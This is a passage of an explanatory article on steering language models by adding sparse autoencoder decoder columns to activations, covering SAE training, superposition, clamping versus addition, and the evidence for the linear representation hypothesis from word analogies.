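# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder decoder columns, and the assumption that concepts are represented linearly

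## Activations, concepts and steering

Steering a language model means changing what it writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. The usual method is to add a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state partway through the computation. Such vectors can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal states as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary is a column of the SAE's decoder matrix, and the texts for which the SAE uses a given column often have something recognizable in common, such as French, baseball or legal language. If the column for French is also the model's own internal vector for French, adding it should make the output more French and change nothing else. Researchers disagree about whether SAE columns match the model's own vectors in this way.

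### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Most language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector learned in training, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into scores for the next token.

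Information moves only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's vector at "bar" is the same in both, because the words that distinguish the pub from the metal rod come later.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that for any one token

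final vector = token's starting vector + update from layer 1 + update from layer 2 + …

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. In GPT-2-XL (2019), it is 1,600 wide. An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer for one token.

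If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, each could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with a length and a direction. For example, (6, 8) points the same way as (3, 4) but is twice as long. Let the arrow u = (0.6, 0.8) stand for French, and the arrow v = (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to it, for formality. Both have length 1. A formal text with a French word or two in it might produce the activation u + 2v = (2.2, −0.4). The amount of French is the dot product of the activation and u, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products: 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1. The dot product with v gives the formality, which is 2. Adding 3u moves the activation to (4, 2), which raises French from 1 to 4 and leaves formality at 2, although both coordinates have changed.

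The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real models work this way, with far more numbers and concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each concept has its own direction and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The hypothesis concerns only how a model stores its results. A model may need many layers of non-linear computation to work out that a text is ironic, but it could still write the answer into the stream along a single direction.

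### Adding a vector during the forward pass

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from just two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They recorded a model's activations at one layer for each prompt and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones. Then they gave the model an ordinary prompt. When the forward pass (one run of the computation, from tokens to next-token scores) reached the same layer, they replaced the activation x with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, and let the remaining layers run as usual. After the opening words "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the model with the steering vector added continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

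One pair of completions is weak evidence, but Turner and colleagues also measured how often steering worked. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent without the vector. In OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, steering against toxic language lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but also raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

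A steering vector changes a model's activations directly, without changing the input text or the model's weights, the stored numbers that define its layers. Prompting changes the input text, and fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Whoever adds a steering vector can stop adding it at any token.

Adding a vector can steer a model partly because of how the residual stream works. Later layers take the whole sum in the stream as their input, and a vector added by a researcher enters that sum in the same way as one added by an earlier layer. But according to *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, every later layer computes its own update from the altered stream, and does so non-linearly. Adding a vector at layer 10 changes what layers 11, 12 and 13 add, in ways that no simple formula predicts. The architecture therefore does not guarantee that steering will work as intended,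 and the case for it has to rest on experiments.

### Neurons and superposition

If concepts are directions, the simplest arrangement would give each concept its own coordinate. Researchers were looking for this arrangement before transformer language models existed. They studied neurons, which are single coordinates, especially those inside an MLP. There, a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinates different from all other directions. Some neurons tracked a single property, such as punctuation, sentiment or grammatical number, but most neurons in language models did not.

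Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and also for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who sorts neurons by the texts that activate them would have to file this one under both computer security and the Bible. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. (This one is less of a muddle than it looks, since it pushes the model toward the word "John" both times. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, or fewer. Earlier researchers had mostly gone by what neurons respond to, and on that measure neurons look hopeless.)

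The coordinates of the residual stream seemed even less likely to correspond to concepts. In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Any single coordinate therefore looks arbitrary, and it nearly is. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by matching coordinates in one model with their best counterparts in another. The average correlation was 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but appeared in every pair of models compared.

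The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all perpendicular to one another, which means two on a sheet of paper, three in a room and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL. If the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. This adds almost no directions in two dimensions but a great many in 1,600, where two directions picked at random are already nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle, is typically about 1/√1600, or 0.025, which puts them within about a degree and a half of perpendicular.

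If the directions for two concepts overlap with a cosine of 0.1, a text full of one concept also registers as containing a trace of the other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and they argue that a network can tolerate it when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one text. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

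That pentagon can produce a polysemantic neuron. If one arrow lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate responds to all five concepts: fully to the one on the axis, at 0.31 to each of its two neighbors, and at −0.81 to each of the other two. Steering one concept also changes the readings for the other four. Adding 3 units along one arrow raises the readings for its two neighbors by about 0.9 and lowers the readings for the other two by about 2.4. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, the effect on any one other concept would be far smaller, but many more concepts would be affected.

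Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over from toy networks to language models. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes alternatives, including a model whose concepts are exactly at right angles to one another but not aligned with the coordinate axes.

### A chain of three claims

Superposition leaves anyone who wants to steer with a search problem. The directions exist, on this account, but they do not lie along the coordinates, and there are too many to hunt down one at a time with contrasting prompts. Contrasts have a weakness of their own as well: as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, other properties that happen to go along with the concept in the chosen texts can contaminate the resulting vector. An SAE needs no contrasts and no list of concepts,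 and one training run yields thousands of columns. The reason for expecting those columns to steer is a chain of three claims:

1. The model represents concepts as directions in activation space.
2. The SAE's decoder columns are those directions.
3. Adding one column to an activation changes that one concept and leaves the others alone.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, write the hypothesis that concepts are directions as z = Ac, where z is the activation, c lists how much of each concept is present, and A is a matrix with one column per concept. If an SAE has found column k of A, adding λ times that column to z gives A(c + λeₖ), where eₖ has a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere. This is exactly the activation of a text with more of concept k and the same amount of everything else. So, in theory,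 steering changes only the intended concept if concepts are directions and the SAE's decoder columns match them.

However, there may be no text that would produce the steered activation. If λ is large enough, the activation will be unlike any that the later layers received in training, and the equation doesn't describe how they would process it. When concepts outnumber dimensions, different lists c can also give the same activation. In the pentagon, one unit of each of a concept's two neighbors adds up to 0.62 units of that concept, so an activation in that direction could represent one concept or two. The algebra also assumes that the SAE found column k, but it might have found a blend of column k and several others.

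Researchers take four main views of steering with decoder columns. The most confident view is that the columns are the model's own concept directions, so steering with the right one should work. Joshi and colleagues ask for a guarantee that training recovers the true directions, since without one a column may blend several concepts and shift all of them together. Others care more about results than about what the columns represent, and argue that vectors built in other ways steer better, such as the difference between average activations on texts with and without a concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) rejects the assumption that concepts are represented linearly, having trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths.

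## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and how its columns steer

To train an SAE, researchers run a language model on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and fit the SAE to those vectors while keeping the model's own weights fixed. If a column points along the model's direction for French, it does so because that helped the SAE reconstruct many activations from only a few columns each. How much to trust the columns as steering vectors therefore depends on the training objective.

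### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE consists of two matrices and two bias vectors. From an activation x, the encoder computes a code z, with one number per latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then turns the code into an approximate copy of the activation, the reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is one latent's reading direction. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with x and adds the latent's bias, and ReLU (a rectified linear unit) replaces any negative result with zero. A latent is therefore either inactive, with a value of zero, or active by some positive amount. The decoder multiplies each latent's column dᵢ by its value zᵢ and adds up the results:

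x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The constant vector b_dec covers what activations have in common, which leaves the columns to describe how one activation differs from another.

The code is much longer than the activation, but nearly all of its entries are zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

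Training adjusts both matrices and both biases by gradient descent, in small steps that lower a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the activation and its reconstruction. The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. ReLU leaves no entry negative, so here the norm is just the sum of the entries. λ sets the weight of the L1 norm relative to the squared error, and a larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions.

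Neither accurate reconstruction nor extreme sparsity is enough to make an SAE's columns interpretable. An SAE with twice as many latents as the activation has coordinates could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each coordinate two columns, one for positive values and one for negative, but these columns would just reproduce the coordinates that were hard to interpret. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with unlimited latents could rebuild every activation from a single column by having columns everywhere in the space. The hope is that with a large but limited dictionary and few active latents, the most efficient way to rebuild activations is to use the model's own concept directions, but the loss does not measure whether the SAE does this.

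What researchers actually want to keep small is the number of active latents, known as the L0 norm. Gradient descent can't minimize that number directly. Lowering a latent's value from 2 to 1.9 leaves the count unchanged, so the count has no slope to follow until the value reaches zero, where it jumps. The L1 norm has a slope of 1 at every positive value, however small, and so it keeps pressing weak latents down until they switch off. (A penalty on the squares of the values would lose its slope near zero and leave many latents faintly active.)

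However, training can reduce the L1 penalty without switching off any latents. If it halves a latent's value and doubles the length of its column, the reconstruction stays the same and that latent's penalty falls by half. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. The usual fix is to hold every column at length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead let the lengths vary and multiplied each latent's value by the length of its column when computing the penalty, which also prevents the problem. Either way, only the column's direction carries information. The codes show how strongly a concept tends to be present, so anyone choosing a steering strength has to look at them.

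### Three columns in a plane

A dictionary of three columns in two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Let the columns have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. The biases are zero and the encoder is the decoder's transpose, so each latent's reading direction is the same vector as its column. Some real SAEs also use the decoder's transpose as the encoder, including those in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), where this halves the number of trainable parameters.

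If the input is 2a₁, its dot products with the three reading directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2a₁ exactly, even though its columns overlap.

Now let the input be a₁ + a₂, with one unit of each of two concepts. Its dot products with a₁ and a₂ are both 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because a₁ · a₂ = −0.5. Its dot product with a₃ is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The code is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is half the size of the input. This error comes from the encoder. The columns would rebuild the input exactly from the code (1, 1, 0), but the encoder can't produce that code from this input.

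The example also shows how the L1 penalty selects among codes that give the same reconstruction. The three columns add up to zero, so raising all three values by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. The codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) all produce 2a₁, but their L1 norms are 2, 5 and 8, so the penalty favors the first, which has a single active latent. This relies on the assumption that concepts are sparse. If a text really contained three units of the first concept and one of each of the others, its activation would also be 2a₁, and the SAE would still encode it as (2, 0, 0). When concepts often occur together, one merged column can also give a lower L1 penalty than two separate ones.

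### Shrinkage, and how TopK and JumpReLU avoid it

Even when the right latent is active on its own, the L1 penalty distorts its value. Take the input 2a₁ again, leave the columns where they are, and ask which value z of the first latent gives the lowest loss if λ is 0.4:

(2 − z)² + 0.4z

The slope of this expression is −2(2 − z) + 0.4, which is zero at z = 1.8. The perfect reconstruction, z = 2, has a loss of 0.8, while z = 1.8 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. Training therefore produces a value that is too low, which is called shrinkage.

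The penalty subtracts λ/2 from a latent's true value, so weaker latents lose a larger share. With λ at 0.4, a true value of 2 loses a tenth, a true value of 0.5 loses two fifths, and anything at or below 0.2 becomes zero. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives this result for a one-dimensional case and measures the effect in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. At every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average more than 10 percent shorter than the activations.

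For steering, it matters more whether the penalty also changes the columns' directions. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder of a trained SAE and trained the decoder further without the penalty. Replacing activations with reconstructions makes a model worse at predicting text, and the extra training removed about 24 percent of that damage on average. Rescaling each latent without changing any column's direction removed 16 percent. At the layer they studied most closely, the columns rotated by about 11 degrees on average, and those of weak but frequently active latents rotated more. That is a modest correction, but the extra training started from columns that the penalty had already shaped, so an SAE trained without the penalty from the beginning might have learned different ones.

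In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the encoder doing two tasks. It determines which latents are active and estimates how strongly each one is active. The penalty is useful for the first task but only introduces error in the second. Their gated SAE computes the two separately and applies the penalty only to the first. It needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

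TopK is a simpler solution. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero, so the number of active latents is fixed in advance and the loss is just the squared error. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active on each token and then searching for the values that would best rebuild the activation. On average, these values were higher than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but not in TopK SAEs. However, TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated its context, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, still uses TopK to avoid the bias of the L1 penalty.

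JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. Suppose a latent's value before the activation function is 2 on texts with its concept and, because of interference from other concepts, 0.3 on texts without it. ReLU keeps the 0.3. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 removes the 0.3 without changing the 2.

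With thresholds in place, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) could penalize the number of active latents directly. For any single activation, a small change in a threshold almost never changes that number, but the average over many activations falls smoothly as the threshold rises, because some of them always lie just above it. Training estimates the slope of this average from the activations that land close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents.

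With all of these changes, the decoder still adds up columns in proportion to the code. The changes also don't make latents noticeably easier to understand. When people rated latents without knowing which kind of SAE they came from, they gave those from gated SAEs about the same scores as those from the older design.

### What researchers do with latents

The latents of a newly trained SAE are numbered but unlabeled. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which its value is highest, and a person or a language model writes a short description of what the texts share. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet had its highest values on texts about trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, so Templeton and colleagues labeled it transit infrastructure. It was also weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. This weak activity may reflect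 a broad idea of passing through things, or it may be noise. We can't tell which from the label, because it is based only on the texts with the highest values.

Many latents never get a label. In the SAE with 34 million latents, about 65 percent were dead, meaning that they weren't active on any of 10 million sample tokens. Gao and colleagues cut the dead share to 7 percent in an SAE with 16 million latents, partly by initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose and letting the two change independently during training. Large SAEs also miss some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them. A mixture of related columns can still help reconstruct a concept that has no column of its own, but no single column can be used to steer toward it.

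Once labeled, a latent can serve as a detector. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for latents that detect a particular language. They ran about 100 sentences in that language through a model and kept the latents that were active on all of them. Nearly all of these were also active on strings of random tokens, which suggests that they respond to punctuation, spacing or other general features of text. After Wong and colleagues removed those, fewer than five latents per language typically remained. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest remaining latent for each language other than English was active on its own language and near zero on the other four tested. Labeling latents only by what activates them would have marked many of the discarded ones as language detectors.

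Latents also help researchers trace how a model arrives at an output. Researchers can ablate a latent by setting its value to zero, then rerun the later layers to see how the prediction changes. Ablating millions of latents one by one would take too long, so they often use attribution, a quick estimate based on the slope of the output score. In two examples that Templeton and colleagues checked, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of ablation, compared with only 0.12 for the latents' activation values. The most active latents on a text therefore don't necessarily affect the next token most, which matters when choosing a column to steer with.

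Gao and colleagues ablated single latents to measure how widely their effects spread. In GPT-2 small, ablating one latent changed the scores of the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of possible tokens, while ablating one coordinate of the residual stream changed about 60 percent. So latents are more selective than coordinates in their effects as well as in what activates them. This partly supports the claim that one column changes one concept, but 10 percent of the vocabulary is still thousands of tokens, which may not all belong to the same concept.

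### Why the column and not the reading direction

Each latent has two vectors, a reading direction in the encoder and a column in the decoder, and either could plausibly be taken as the concept's direction. Researchers steer with the decoder column because of a problem that neuroscientists had encountered before.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a brain recording with two channels. The first picks up a signal of interest s together with a distracting signal from the heartbeat, h, and the second picks up only the heartbeat:

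channel 1 = s + h, channel 2 = h

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s, so the channels get the weights (1, −1). Someone who read those weights as a map of the signal would conclude that it is equally strong in both channels, when the second contains none of it. A surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, the weights that extract a signal, and a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to cancel everything other than its signal, which can make its direction very different from the pattern's. For one signal, the pattern can be calculated from the filter because it is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the filter's output. Channel 2 varies with the heartbeat and not with s, so its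 entry in the pattern is zero. In general, the filter and pattern point the same way only if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of real brain data.

Jørgensen and Hansen take an SAE's decoder vectors, rather than its encoder vectors, as the representations of concepts because the encoder consists of filters and the decoder consists of patterns.

The three columns in the plane show what goes wrong otherwise. The encoder in that example halved the values when a₁ and a₂ occurred together. If they occur together often, a better reading direction for the first latent is r₁ = (1, 0.58), whose dot product is 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂. The corresponding choice for the second latent is r₂ = (0, 1.15). With these, the input a₁ + a₂ produces the code (1, 1, 0), and the decoder rebuilds it exactly. The improved reading direction r₁ leans 30 degrees away from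 the column a₁. As a detector of the first concept it is better than the column, but it is a bad steering vector, because

r₁ = 1.33a₁ + 0.67a₂

Adding a₁ introduces only the first concept, while adding r₁ would also introduce two thirds of a unit of the second.

In an SAE whose encoder is the decoder's transpose, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are identical, so there is no choice to make between them. In all other SAEs, the argument for using the decoder column is sound but limited. Haufe and colleagues add that a pattern is only as good as the decomposition behind it. If an SAE has split activations into the wrong parts, its columns accurately show how those wrong parts appear in the activations. The training loss also covers only the layer where the SAE sits, and doesn't measure what later layers do when a researcher adds more of a column.

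### Adding a column and clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer with a latent is to add its column d with a steering strength α, just as Turner and colleagues added their "Love" minus "Hate" vector:

x′ = x + αd

Steering this way doesn't require training a new SAE. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer, a software library that can fetch SAE vectors from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of latents. Adding the vectors takes little computing time. In their test, adding vectors at all 28 layers of a small model slowed batched generation of long outputs by 6.5 percent.

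A steering vector can also combine several columns. Wong and colleagues took the few latents that LangFIR found for a language, multiplied each latent's column by the latent's average value on that language, and added the results. They scaled the sum to length 1 and used it as v in x + αv.

Clamping fixes the latent's value instead. Templeton and colleagues used it for their steering experiments, including the one in which Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The procedure has four steps:

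1. Run the SAE on x to get the code z and the reconstruction x̂.
2. Store the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Replace the chosen latent's value z_f with α and decode the altered code.
4. Add the error e back, and pass the result to the next layer.

Because the decoder only adds up columns, changing z_f to α changes the reconstruction by (α − z_f)d. The steered activation is therefore

x′ = x̂ + (α − z_f)d + e

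and since x̂ + e is x,

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d

So clamping also adds a multiple of d, but the multiple depends on the input. If α is 5, clamping adds 5d at a token where the latent is inactive, adds d where its value is 4, and subtracts 2d where its value is 7.

The two operations are identical on tokens where the latent is inactive, which is most tokens. They are also nearly identical when α is much larger than the latent's normal values, as it often is in practice. Templeton and colleagues expressed α as a multiple of the latent's highest value on the training texts and typically tried multiples up to 10. At a multiple of 10, subtracting z_f changes the strength by at most a tenth on activations like those in the training texts. The difference is largest when the aim is to suppress a concept. Clamping the latent to zero removes its contribution where it is active and leaves other tokens unchanged,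 whereas adding a fixed negative multiple of the decoder column changes every token, even where the concept is absent.

The formula also shows that clamping does not require the full reconstruction. With ReLU or JumpReLU, it requires only one reading direction and its bias (plus the threshold for JumpReLU) to compute z_f, and one decoder column to apply the change. With TopK, the whole encoder has to run because a latent's value depends on whether it ranks among the k largest.

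Clamping a latent to zero does not always remove all of a concept. If shrinkage has lowered a true value of 2 to 1.8, the missing 0.2 is in the error term, and step 4 adds it back. Directional ablation, which Wong and colleagues used to test their language latents, avoids this because it doesn't use the encoder. It subtracts (d · x)d from the activation x, where d is the column and has length 1, so nothing along the column remains. But it removes the wrong amount of a concept when columns overlap. For the input a₁ + a₂, the dot product with a₁ is only 0.5, so directional ablation removes half of the first concept's unit. Clamping the first latent to zero with the improved encoder removes the whole unit and leaves exactly a₂.

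Clamping one latent can also change the values of the others. With the original encoder, the input a₁ + a₂ has the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). Clamping the first latent to 3 adds 2.5a₁, so the steered activation is 3.5a₁ + a₂. If this activation is encoded again, its dot product with a₁ is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3, as intended. Its dot product with a₂ is 1 − 1.75 = −0.75, so the second latent drops from 0.5 to zero, even though the activation still contains a full unit of a₂. Later layers of a language model have their own reading directions and could fail to detect a concept in the same way.

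All of this assumes that the error is added back. If someone clamps the latent and passes on only the altered reconstruction, the same example gives 3a₁ + 0.5a₂, which loses half of the second concept regardless of the steering. The loss is considerable in large models. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in its activations, which could leave up to 35 percent in the error. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Replacing the activations at one layer of Pythia-70m raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40, in a result cited by Wright and Sharkey. These losses occur at any α, including the one that leaves the latent's value unchanged.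 A researcher who drops the error and compares the output with the original model's can't tell the effect of the column from the damage done by the SAE.

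## Why concepts may be directions: word analogies and later theory

An SAE can recover a model's concept directions only if the model has them. The best-known early evidence that a trained network might have them came from word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context.

### King − man + woman

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained two simple networks on text. The skip-gram network predicts the words around a given word, and the other network predicts a word from its neighbors. Neither receives a dictionary or any grammar, but words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors.

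The differences between vectors were also meaningful. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose closest word is "queen". The result almost never exactly matches a word's vector, so "closest" means the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it.

To measure how often this works, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar ("great" is to "greater" as "tough" is to what?). They made the questions by combining word pairs. For example, 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. Only the exact word counted as correct, so even a synonym was marked wrong. Their best vectors, which had 1,000 numbers each and were trained on 6 billion words of news, answered 65.6 percent correctly. With a vocabulary of up to a million words,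 guessing would have scored close to zero. The mistakes are often near misses, as when one set of vectors gave tapas as the French counterpart of Japan's sushi.

Averaging the differences from ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to a single pair, and the difference-in-means method for making steering vectors is based on the same idea.

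### What survives the criticism

Mikolov and colleagues mention in parentheses that their search excludes the words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured the effect of this exclusion using skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. When he allowed the question's own words as answers, the closest word was the starting word ("king" in king − man + woman) 93 percent of the time and the added word ("woman") another 5 percent.

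Skipping those words makes the test easier, because the right answer is often the starting word's nearest neighbor. "Bananas" is close to "banana" even without the arithmetic. Linzen found that returning the nearest neighbor and ignoring the other two words answered 70 percent of the questions about plurals correctly. Moving in the opposite direction still answered 45 percent of them. Across all categories, the full method scored 60 percent and the nearest-neighbor rule about 24 percent, so the arithmetic helps but accounts for only part of the score. Scores also vary a lot between tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75 percent on one analogy test and less than 30 percent on a larger one.

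A bad test doesn't show that the vectors lack the structure. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two questions by splitting up the score that the right answer receives. Leaving aside the vectors' lengths, the score of "queen" is

(king − man + woman) · queen = king · queen + (woman − man) · queen

The first term on the right depends only on how similar "king" and "queen" are. It was usually much larger than the part that depends on whether the two differences are parallel, which explains Linzen's results.

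Differences between word vectors can be parallel even when the vectors don't encode which words belong together. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the differences for true pairs with those for shuffled pairs. If the true ones are more parallel, the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country. Several standard sets of word vectors passed this test on a benchmark of 40 relations, but the shared direction was weak. In the vectors they examined most closely, differences for the same relation had small cosines with one another, though the average was positive for every relation.

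Steering requires the property tested with the shuffled pairs. A gender vector should move "king" toward "queen", which changes only gender, rather than toward women in general, which would also change its royalty.

### From word counts to parallel differences

Several explanations of analogies start from how often words occur near each other. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, review them alongside their own theory of language models. The core of the argument takes four steps:

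1. Give each word w a vector v_w, and each neighboring word n a second kind of vector, t_n. Training makes their dot product approximate how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict, on a log scale: v_w · t_n ≈ log [p(n | w) / p(n)].
2. Subtract "man" from "king". The term p(n) cancels, leaving (v_king − v_man) · t_n ≈ log [p(n | king) / p(n | man)].
3. Suppose this ratio is the same for "queen" and "woman", whatever the neighboring word. "Throne" might be 40 times as likely near "king" as near "man", and also 40 times as likely near "queen" as near "woman". For "bread", both ratios might be about 1.
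4. Then v_king − v_man and v_queen − v_woman have the same dot product with every t_n. If the vectors t_n span the whole space, only identical vectors can agree on all of them, so v_king − v_man ≈ v_queen − v_woman. Rearranging gives king − man + woman ≈ queen.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues gave a reason for the first step. In their model, the topic of a text is a vector that drifts slowly as the text goes on, and a word is more likely to appear the more closely its vector matches the topic vector.

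Most of the explanation depends on the third step, which is an assumption about language. It can hold only roughly, since "queen" also appears near bees and chess openings in a way that can't be predicted from "king" and "woman". This is consistent with the weak shared directions that Fournier and colleagues measured. On this account, a concept gets a direction when it changes how often words appear near a given neighbor by the same factor, regardless of the words' other properties.

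### Three meanings of "linear"

A language model's activations differ from word vectors because they depend on all the preceding text. Claims that they are linear have also meant different things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three:

- **Subspace:** the differences between pairs that differ only in one concept all lie along one line, as with queen − king and woman − man.
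- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept. A probe is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with weights fitted to labeled examples.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves others alone.

Steering depends on the third, but much of the evidence concerns the second. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small transformer on records of Othello games and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99 percent. The activations encoded the board linearly in terms of the current player and the opponent, a distinction the researchers had not thought of at first.

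Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis can be tested only for a named model, layer, concept and dataset. Some concepts are counterexamples to the claim that all concepts are directions, such as days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is nearly impossible to refute. They counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify probes, SAEs or steering vectors. Evidence that gender has a direction in the last layer of one model doesn't justify steering toward legal language in the middle of another.

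### Reading directions and steering vectors

At the last layer, the connection between the three meanings follows from how a model computes probabilities. Each token y has an output vector u_y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(x · u_y), where x is the activation. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (u_queen − u_king)

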